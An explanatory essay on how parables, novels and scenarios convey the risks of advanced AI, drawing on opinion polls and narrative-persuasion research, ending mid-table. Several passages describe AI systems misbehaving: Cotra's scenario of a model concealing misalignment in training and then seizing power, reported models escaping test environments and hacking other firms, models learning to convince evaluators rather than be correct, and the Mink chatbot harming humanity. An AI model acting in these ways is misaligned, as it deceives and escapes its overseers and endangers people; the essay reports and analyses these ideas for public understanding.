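# Storytelling and Public Engagement with the Risks of Advanced AI

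## Why advanced AI is hard to explain to the public

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones that companies hope to build next. Some researchers believe the stronger systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. For years, these researchers and sympathetic writers and campaigners have tried to explain that belief to the public, often through stories.

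A parable is a short invented story whose parts stand for the parts of an argument. A novel follows its characters for longer, so it can show people and machines changing their minds. A scenario describes one possible future step by step, with dates, as a forecast, a warning or a plan. A trade book is sold to general readers in ordinary bookshops and usually argues a case, with stories mixed in. A film, whether a cinema documentary or a short online video, adds faces, voices and music.

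### The claims behind the stories

AI may eventually become superintelligent, meaning that it would outperform humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has announced a superintelligence, and the case that one is coming rests largely on trends. One trend concerns AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, the length of task that agents can manage on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in three and a half years. But the report says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

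Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Engineers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They feed a network of simple processing units enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. The finished system usually does well on the kind of examples it has seen, but nobody chose how it does so. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Researchers call a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want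 misalignment. Missing a coin is harmless, but the worry is that a system more capable than the people checking it could make the same sort of error.

Companies and states are racing to build advanced AI. Firms expect a lasting advantage from moving early, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this puts pressure on them to spend less on safeguards. From outside, the result can look absurd. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that in the autumn of 2026 leaders of the companies building the most powerful models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, sees cognitive dissonance in AI advocates who call the technology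 incredibly dangerous and insist that they must build it as quickly as possible. But a company that distrusts its rivals may have good reason to keep pace with them even if every company would prefer to go slower. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best move alone leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would, and it is much harder to dramatise than a villain.

People who know AI mainly from films tend to confuse the question of whether it could harm us with the question of whether it has a mind. Whether machines can have minds or interests of their own is disputed, but the argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on the answer. A chess program beats its opponent without, as far as anyone can tell, wanting to. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities that worry them, such as evading oversight, purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and assume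 nothing about consciousness. If a future system did have experiences, people should consider how they treat it, whether or not it was dangerous.

### Why news reporting fits these claims badly

Journalists report events, and the event at the centre of this debate has not happened. The evidence about risks from future systems comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

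Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stopped in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet bring about a loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By October 2026, Finn was writing about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, and about the urgent public debate that followed. These incidents are news in the ordinary sense, with named companies and something that went wrong. But they still fall well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, and news of a break-in does not explain why anyone would reason from it to human extinction.

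AI risks are easier to explain when it is clear who might be hurt. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. Data centers are a similarly concrete concern for people who live near them. In a survey from early 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 49% of Americans opposed new data center construction in their area and only 21% supported it, and 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Reporters can interview people with these worries. A superintelligence could harm everyone at some point, but it has not yet harmed anyone a reporter could interview.

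The reasoning is also long. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) surveys the published accounts of how control might slip away. One of them, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in 2022, goes roughly like this:

- Developers use current training methods without special countermeasures, and the system comes out misaligned.
- The system is capable enough to behave well during training anyway, so the misalignment doesn't show.
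- People come to trust it.
- They deploy it.
- It later seizes power, so as to decide its own rewards permanently.

Newcomers usually ask first why a machine would want power at all. The common answer is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek it, whatever that goal was. This adds a step to the explanation and still leaves out most of the circumstances, which Bengio and colleagues consider as important as the machine itself: how critical the setting is, what the system has access to, and what its operators permit it to do.

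A long argument is also harder to believe. If a reader gives each of Cotra's five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%, and a reader who doubts any one step will put it far lower. People who make the argument can reply that several different routes lead to the same end, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any single chain of steps. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the explanation even longer, and a headline only has room for the first step or the last.

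### What Americans already think

Americans are worried nonetheless. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

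The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because the question is easy to agree with. A person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen and still think it very unlikely. Other wordings give much lower figures. In a March 2026 survey, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, will cause the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the American magazine The Argument, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters it commissioned around the start of June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The surveys differ in date and population, but the wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap between 27% and 73%.

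General attitudes toward AI are easier to measure. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. Wording mattered here too, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup, which offers a middle answer, found that nearly four in ten saw AI as harmful on balance, up from 31% the year before, as reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

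In the longest survey series, from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The rise came before the scenarios and popular books of 2025, and this figure shows little sign of their influence, though a question about daily life is a poor way to detect views about catastrophe. Concern that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, and the latest figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61% and 44%.

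American opinion about AI also doesn't represent opinion worldwide. In September, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup had found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. Storytellers therefore can't assume that audiences in other countries will be as worried as American ones.

### Attention, understanding, belief and action

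Most of the work of raising alarm about advanced AI has already been done in the United States, but public engagement involves more than alarm. It includes attention, understanding, changes in belief, and action. A woman who watches a video about AI risk is paying attention. She understands if she could explain to a friend why training might go wrong. Her belief has changed if she now thinks the danger is more or less likely than she did before. She acts when she votes on the issue, writes to a representative, gives money or joins a group. Success at one of these does not automatically lead to the next.

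The literature review in GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* found that awareness of AI and familiarity with it are rising, though unevenly across the public. Understanding is harder to measure in a poll, but one Quinnipiac question gives a hint. Asked whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, 52% of respondents chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% had that concern without naming autonomous agents as the greater worry. This isn't a mistake on their part, since misuse is a serious danger too. But it does mean that people can share the storytellers' alarm without having met their argument, which is mostly about machines that do the wrong thing when nobody told them to.

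Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a top voting issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the electorate thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, as did about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see the effects in their own lives. The poll closed in early June, before the autumn's debate over escaped models, so the ranking may have shifted since. People can also act without an opinion about misalignment, for example by objecting to data centers, which became a prominent subject in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

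People also have policies they would like. Quinnipiac's poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development: 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar preference for slowing AI down over stopping it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But many people may lack efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would work and that they can take part in it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts both politicians and companies may see little point in writing to either.

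The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that some warnings make this worse. In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026), she distinguishes doomsaying, which in her view leads to paralysis and resignation, from calls to action, which she thinks restore a sense of agency. She cites no experiment, and the distinction may be hard to apply to a given book or film. Still, the polls are consistent with her worry. A story whose only message is that people should be afraid will repeat what most Americans already feel.

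### Narrative and exposition

A writer who wants to convey more than fear can set about it in two ways. Exposition states claims and gives reasons for them. Narrative is an account of connected events that happen to someone, whether invented or true. Here is one of the claims about training as exposition:

Training rewards an AI system for scoring well on a measure of what its developers want. If the system finds a way to raise its score without doing what they want, training will reward that too.

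And here it is as narrative:

> Ruth ran the complaints desk at a water company. For a year, she gave the new software a good mark every evening that no complaint was left open. In the software's first week without her, every day ended with no open complaints, but the complaint form had disappeared from the website, and on Friday a man with a flooded kitchen phoned to ask why.

Most real works mix exposition and narrative. Bengio and colleagues, for example, use the coin experiment, a very short true story, to illustrate a passage of exposition. The expository version gives the reader a general rule and the reason for it, so she can ask where the rule fails. She will probably remember the story of the flooded kitchen for longer, but she has to work out the rule for herself, and she may well conclude instead that Ruth should have hired a better programmer.

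## How stories change what readers believe

A reader can remember the flooded kitchen without having changed her mind about anything. Researchers usually explain how stories persuade as a series of steps. The story holds the reader's attention, it produces images and feelings, she takes a character's side, she argues back less than she otherwise would, and a remote event comes to feel near. The standard models of persuasion don't describe someone reading a thriller well, because they assume that people either weigh the arguments or rely on a shortcut, such as the speaker's credentials. Persuasion research long concentrated on speeches, adverts and other messages that openly argue a case.

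### From attention to belief

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used the term "transportation" for absorption in a story, which they treated as a single state combining attention, imagery and feeling. They took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. An absorbed reader may lose touch with facts that contradict the story.

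Newer work suggests that absorption in a story is less total than it once seemed. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes studies in which viewers' attention rose and fell during a film, peaking at suspenseful moments, and the most absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a story to influence real decisions, because a reader who completely forgot the real world could not connect the story to it.

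Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals while reading or watching. It often, but not always, accompanies transportation. A reader may be gripped by the disappearing complaint form and still think Ruth is a fool. A reader who identifies with Ruth shares her small relief at an evening with no open complaints, and may see why a sensible person would keep giving good marks.

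People who notice that someone is trying to change their mind tend to push back, usually by counterarguing, or silently producing objections. Psychologists call this reaction reactance. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, describe two ways a story might prevent it. An absorbed reader may not notice the attempt to persuade, and a reader who feels connected to a character may trust that character enough not to question a strange claim. Green and Brock add an idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes effort. If so, someone in the middle of a good story would be reluctant to stop and make that effort.

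The last step concerns psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time, place, likelihood or connection to oneself. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues point out in *The As-If Machine* (2026) that people can't experience most of the events that policy is supposed to prevent, so these events stay abstract. For most people, losing control of a superintelligence feels remote in all four ways. A story can make it feel closer by setting it at a particular time and place and showing whom it harms. But a story can be absorbing without making its events feel close. Green and Brock note that a reader can be swept up in *Hamlet* without thinking that the outcome affects current politics.

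### The transportation experiments

To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rated each from 1 to 7, so totals could run from 15 to 105. Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from *How We Die*, a bestseller by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. In it, a college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. To check the scale, Green and Brock wrote another version in which Katie is unharmed and giggles at a clown who blows bubbles. The average score was about 74 for the original story and 62 for this version.

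In the first experiment, 97 students read the murder story and then answered questions about matters it implied but never stated, such as how often stabbings happen, whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and whether the world is just. Green and Brock split the students at the median transportation score. The more absorbed half thought violence was more common and leaned towards restricting patients' freedom, though this second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two halves did not differ reliably on whether the world is just. In a larger experiment with 274 students, the more absorbed half also saw the world as less just.

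An experiment with 69 students came closest to observing counterarguing directly. After finishing a story, the students reread it and circled anything that seemed false, a task the researchers named after Pinocchio. The more absorbed half drew about 4 circles each, compared with nearly 11 for the less absorbed half. This fits the theory that absorption reduces counterarguing, but the effect could also run the other way, because a reader who keeps noticing things that seem false will have trouble getting absorbed.

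The belief results raise the same doubt, since people who already think the world is violent may find a murder story more gripping. Green and Brock addressed this in a separate study of 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict absorption. They also tried to control absorption by telling some students to read as if preparing to play the older sister and others to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. The instructions made surprisingly little difference, and several of the students looking for hard words reported getting too caught up in the story to continue.

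In the last experiment, with 258 students, Green and Brock switched to a story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. This time, hunting for hard words while reading did reduce absorption, and it also reduced agreement with what the story implied about loyalty and friendship. This is the paper's best evidence that absorption causes belief, although the word hunt may also affect reading in other ways.

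Green and Brock presented the murder as a newspaper report, a piece of magazine fiction or, in one experiment, a physician's dream, and found no consistent difference in how absorbed students were or what they believed. About a third of the students in the dream experiment couldn't correctly say afterwards whether the events had happened. These results should encourage novelists, but Gerrig and a colleague had earlier found that readers also took in false claims from fiction, including the claim that mental illness is contagious.

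Many later studies found the same basic pattern. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis, pooled results from 76 articles and reported them as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Transportation correlated strongly with feelings that matched the story (0.57), and less so with attitudes (0.44), intentions (0.31) and beliefs (0.26). More absorbed readers had somewhat fewer critical thoughts (−0.20). People were more absorbed when they could picture the plot (0.29) and when the events seemed lifelike (0.27). A reader's general tendency to get lost in stories, which writers can't control, was about as strongly correlated with absorption as either of these (0.30).

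All of these figures come from comparing more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. To find out how much a story changes people, researchers also need a group who never read it.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

Experiments that compare readers of a story with non-readers usually report an effect size in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical gap between one person's answer and the average. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and non-readers average 50 with an SD of 20. If readers average 54, the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader now ranks above about 58 of every 100 non-readers instead of 50. This could mean that everyone moved four points or that a few people moved a long way, so the effect size doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

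*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) is the standard reference for comparisons of stories with a control group. The largest meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), pooled 77 experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants, all using radio, television or film. Oschatz and Marker used 14 studies for a harder test, comparing stories with leaflets or lectures on the same subject. The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations (SD), converted in Braddock and Dillard's case from correlations of 0.17 to 0.23.

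| Outcome | Story against a control group (Braddock and Dillard) | Story against no story or an unrelated one (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story against exposition, straight afterwards (Oschatz and Marker) | Story against exposition, after a delay (Oschatz and Marker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.02* | 0.11* |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
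| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 | not measured | 0.15 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Stories clearly work better than no message. Their effect on behaviour (0.47) is the largest, but it rests on only five studies, so that ranking probably shouldn't be given much weight. Stories have only a small advantage over exposition, and for beliefs they may have none. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, is partly consistent with this, since it links statistics with beliefs and attitudes, and stories with intentions. The case about advanced AI begins with beliefs, such as the belief that training can produce the wrong goals, and the evidence that a story beats a clear explanation is weakest for beliefs.

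Rahmani and colleagues made the same comparison for film and broadcast stories and found a pooled advantage of 0.23 SD, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. They suspect that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. None of the experiments they found tested this properly, because participants in the direct comparisons had to watch whatever they were given. Their pooled effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories and only 0.11 SD in field experiments, where the true effect could again be zero.

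The medium of a story may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, reports a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's smaller set of studies, print did slightly better than audio and video, but the difference was not reliable. The answer matters to writers of books and online scenarios.

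Stories seem to affect beliefs for longer than a day. Rahmani and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 SD straight after the story and 0.20 SD between a week and two years later. But the two figures come from different studies, and the effect shrank in nearly all studies that measured it both early and late. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over exposition was about the same after an average of two months (0.16 SD) as at the start (0.14 SD). The effects of both kinds of message may have faded together, which Oschatz and Marker think is most likely, so this result doesn't show that beliefs held steady.

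Two of the results should worry storytellers. Transportation explained only a small part of stories' advantage over exposition in the few studies where Oschatz and Marker could test it, so even if absorbed readers are easier to persuade, something else may explain most of the advantage. And Rahmani and colleagues, who had only four studies to go on, could not establish that stories change how important people think an issue is. This matters because the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely did not see the issue as important.

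### The As-If Machine

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether stories make a risk feel closer by having people write the story themselves. In their As-If Machine, participants first fill in a form about their circumstances. A language model uses the answers to write an opening in which a policy failure affects the participant's life, predicts what would follow, and arranges the consequences into a plot. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words, which they can accept with the Tab key or ignore. Participants accepted about 17% of the suggestions. They expressed the worry in the stories themselves, while the system mostly contributed objects and places.

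The first experiment had 1,007 participants, all American adults. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. Another read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by immunotherapy. A third used the machine to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but its subject was a cyberattack on satellites, and its ready-made story came from a NATO workshop. Participants rated how close the issue felt and answered questions about policy.

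| Effect of co-writing, in SD | Felt closeness, against ready-made story | Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, against ready-made story | Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but co-writing shifted attitudes more than three times as far on satellites (0.54 SD) as on science funding (0.16 SD), compared with reading the ready-made story. The average co-writer would be more supportive than about 71% of those readers on satellites and about 56% on science funding, where 50% would mean no effect.

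The ready-made stories are much closer to a published book or film. Subtracting one column of results from another gives a rough comparison with unrelated writing. By that estimate, the stories raised closeness by about half an SD in both experiments and changed attitudes by roughly −0.06 SD on science and 0.13 SD on satellites. So a competent story that thousands of people could read made the issue feel closer but changed opinions little.

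Ashkinaze and colleagues think that attitudes to science funding didn't change along with closeness because most people's attitudes were already settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. Among people who had not written about the issue, political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9%) than to satellites (0.7%). A given increase in closeness was also associated with a larger difference in attitudes on satellites. These findings fit the explanation, but it remains a plausible guess because the researchers didn't vary how settled people's attitudes were.

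The questions themselves may explain part of the gap. One of the two questions about attitudes to science asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and imagining a delay at the doctor's gives little reason to change that answer. For the satellite experiment, the researchers switched to seven questions about importance, spending and voting. They also looked into several other explanations, including a ceiling on how far answers could rise, and found little support for them.

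Neither topic was AI risk, and it isn't obvious which one AI resembles. Americans hear about AI constantly and most have a general opinion of it, as with science funding. Far fewer are likely to have a settled view on specific questions, such as who should test a model before its release, and a story might have more effect on those. The experiments also measured all effects within minutes of the writing, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

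A future that feels near to readers may still be wrong, because the steps from attention to closeness don't depend on whether the story is true. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) warn that people are bad at predicting their own emotions even in situations they know well, and that an unfamiliar technology makes this harder. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a system like theirs to make an invented threat feel personal.

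### Where the mechanism fails

Familiarity with a story's subject makes the story easier to enter but leaves less room for attitudes to change. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports a study in which 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion. Van Laer and colleagues cite it as showing that readers who knew fraternity life, or were close to someone gay, were more absorbed. Across all the studies they examined, familiarity and transportation had a correlation of 0.21. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the As-If Machine moved attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with the ready-made story, but it had almost no effect among those who knew more. Experience can also contradict a story, and Green and Appel think a reader who notices this is likely to become critical and less absorbed. For example, an engineer who has trained AI systems may give up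 on a novel at the first scene that gets the training wrong.

When readers notice that a story is meant to persuade them, reactance and counterarguing should return. Van Laer and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that obviously commercial stories absorb people less for this reason. The best available evidence suggests that having a message does little harm in itself. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 SD for dramas made to persuade and 0.24 SD for films and programmes made to entertain. The comparison is rough, because the two groups covered different topics and the dramas made to persuade were more often tested in the field, where effects tend to be smaller. A message might still do harm if a character stops the plot to deliver it.

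Implausible events give readers a reason to doubt a story. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was among the details that participants most often praised and most often complained about. It made the consequence concrete, but some participants didn't believe the number. Others accepted that waits could be long but doubted that research grants affected them. In the satellite stories, people objected to the scale of the disaster, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet these stories changed attitudes more than the science stories did, despite drawing more complaints about plausibility, so a story can evidently change attitudes even if it meets some disbelief. Writers about superintelligence face both objections, since they need concrete details to make the danger imaginable and the danger they describe is the death of everyone.

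A reader can also be absorbed in a story and miss its point. In about 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment, participants said they had become wrapped up in their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. Some satellite participants said their stories never explained how the attack caused the disruption, or how better security could have prevented it. Nuland wrote the original version of "Murder at the Mall" to explain what happens in the body as a person dies, but Green and Brock's most absorbed readers came away with firmer views about shopping malls and psychiatric patients.

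Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that a personal story has to stay connected to its political cause in a way readers find believable. Readers of Ruth's story would probably learn more from a sentence in which an engineer shows her that removing the complaint form was the quickest way to a good mark than from a deeper flood.

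## Parables and analogies that carry a technical argument

That sentence from the engineer would turn Ruth's story into a parable. The software would stand for an AI system, the evening mark for the score it earns in training, and the missing complaint form for a way of scoring well without doing the job. Readers would still have to decide whether real AI systems resemble the software. Writers have been asking the public to make this kind of judgement about learning machines since at least 1960.

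### Wishes that come true

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the view that a machine can only do what someone has put into it, and so will always stay under control. As a counterexample, he cited existing programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. He used old stories about magic to explain why this might be dangerous.

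In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, can't stop it, and is close to drowning when the master returns. The broom stands for a machine that follows instructions literally, and the rising water for results that arrive faster than people can react. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before finding it. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help if the operator realizes too late that he should press it. The master who returns and fixes everything has no counterpart in Wiener's argument, but readers may still find him reassuring.

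In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then visits to say that machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200. The paw stands for the machine, the wish for the purpose someone programs into it, and the son for everything the man cared about and didn't think to mention. Norbert Wiener's moral was that people who can't interrupt a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

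Wiener's other tale, about the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well because the genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees it. It acts on a grudge rather than a literal reading of an instruction. Wiener's examples without magic are duller than the monkey's paw but safer, because readers are less likely to blame the outcome on cruelty. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules could lose the country while winning on points.

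The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice among recurring scares, from Pandora to the Y2K bug, and complains that AI dystopias give machines "a parochial alpha-male psychology". That complaint seems fair for many films, but it doesn't apply to the broom in the sorcerer's apprentice, which has no psychology.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the story of King Midas for the same purpose as Wiener used the monkey's paw. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he can't eat. The golden touch stands for the objective given to a machine, and being able to eat is what Midas left out of it. Russell concluded that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that remain unsure what people want.

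All these wish stories, including that of Midas, illustrate the case of a machine that pursues the purpose someone gave it. They don't illustrate a different error that can arise in training, where a system may come to pursue something nobody asked for.

### Paperclips, owls and gorillas

The most famous example of a machine with a worthless goal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The essay imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into facilities for making them. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves people out, and their silliness illustrates the premise that great intelligence can serve a stupid goal as well as a wise one. The conversion of the Earth illustrates the claim that more power and materials help with almost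 any goal. The example concerns what such a goal would lead to, and Bostrom needs a separate argument for how a machine would get one. People often object that no company would want that many paperclips, which is true but bears only on how a machine would get the goal.

Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about the order in which people do things. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and look after their young, and set out to find an owl's egg. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. A few sparrows stay behind to work on taming and soon discover how difficult it is without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

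The owl stands for superintelligence, the egg hunt for the race to build it, and taming for research on how to control it. The sparrows who stay behind are the researchers. The fable is dated in one respect, since developers have now spent years practising on weaker systems, as if the sparrows had brought home a series of steadily larger birds. People still dispute whether this practice prepares anyone for superintelligence. Developers also have at least some influence over the goals of the systems they build, whereas the sparrows can't choose an owl's appetite.

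Russell's gorilla problem uses a true story instead of a fable. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. In the analogy, the gorillas stand for people and the humans for machines more intelligent than their makers. An obvious objection is that humans and gorillas both evolved, and machines may not have. *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich, discusses the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection too, and so acquire the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures.

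This objection would be strong only if the danger depended on machines having such drives. Most people who harm gorillas have nothing against them and simply want timber or farmland from the places where they live. The true story therefore contains two premises that readers can easily confuse. A more intelligent species may fight for dominance, which depends on an evolved temperament, but it may also do terrible damage without that temperament, while pursuing something else.

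### The game of gods

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) turns the gorilla problem into a comic parable. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban further AI progress, and Nate Soares is its president. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the parable at length in its *Book Review*. In the parable, each god sponsors one family of living things and competes with the others for dominion over the Earth. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids, the family that includes humans, announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods can't see why. The last column below gives the doubt about AI that each god's objection most resembles.

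| God | Objection to the hominids | Similar doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion | They have no armour, claws or poison. | A program has no weapons. |
| Smallpox | Infection kills them. | People can switch it off. |
| Whale | Other animals have bigger brains. | Other computers are bigger. |
| Redwood | Nothing in their metabolism makes rocket fuel. | A program can't make physical things. |
| Bacteria | Brains have not been much of an advantage in billions of years. | Nothing like this has ever happened. |

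The redwood-god makes the most instructive mistake, which is to assume that a species must grow whatever it uses. It therefore expects any creature that reaches orbit to be tall and narrow with a hard shell. Humans got there by making the rocket and its fuel in factories. The parable's premise is that a sufficiently intelligent being can acquire abilities its body lacks. For an AI system, this could mean paying or persuading people to do physical work.

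The parable is funny because readers know who won, and hindsight makes reasonable objections look foolish. Billions of years of evidence supported the bacteria-god's view. Most hominid species have died out, including the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, so a god who bet on brains could easily have lost.

The hominid-god also attributes the rise in human abilities almost entirely to the brain. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a generation of animals dies, everything they learned dies with them. Humans largely escaped this by teaching one another, and people with modern brains lived for a very long time before anyone made rocket fuel. Pope therefore thinks the sudden rise in human abilities had causes specific to evolution and gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

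The parable ends with victory, leaving open what the winner does next. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for having no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. One possible answer is that some people care about monkeys, which raises the question of what a powerful machine would care about.

### Mink

Mink is an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged, a normal aim for companies that sell AI companions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways it might behave after becoming superintelligent. The table, including its comparisons with living things, follows the account in Astral Codex Ten.

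| Version | Training target | What Mink learns to prefer | What Mink does once powerful | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | User engagement | Delighted human users | Keeps people in cages and makes them chat happily all day | None |
| One minor complication | User engagement | Artificial partners over real ones | Kills all humans and talks to AIs it has built as ideal partners | Men who prefer anime characters to real women |
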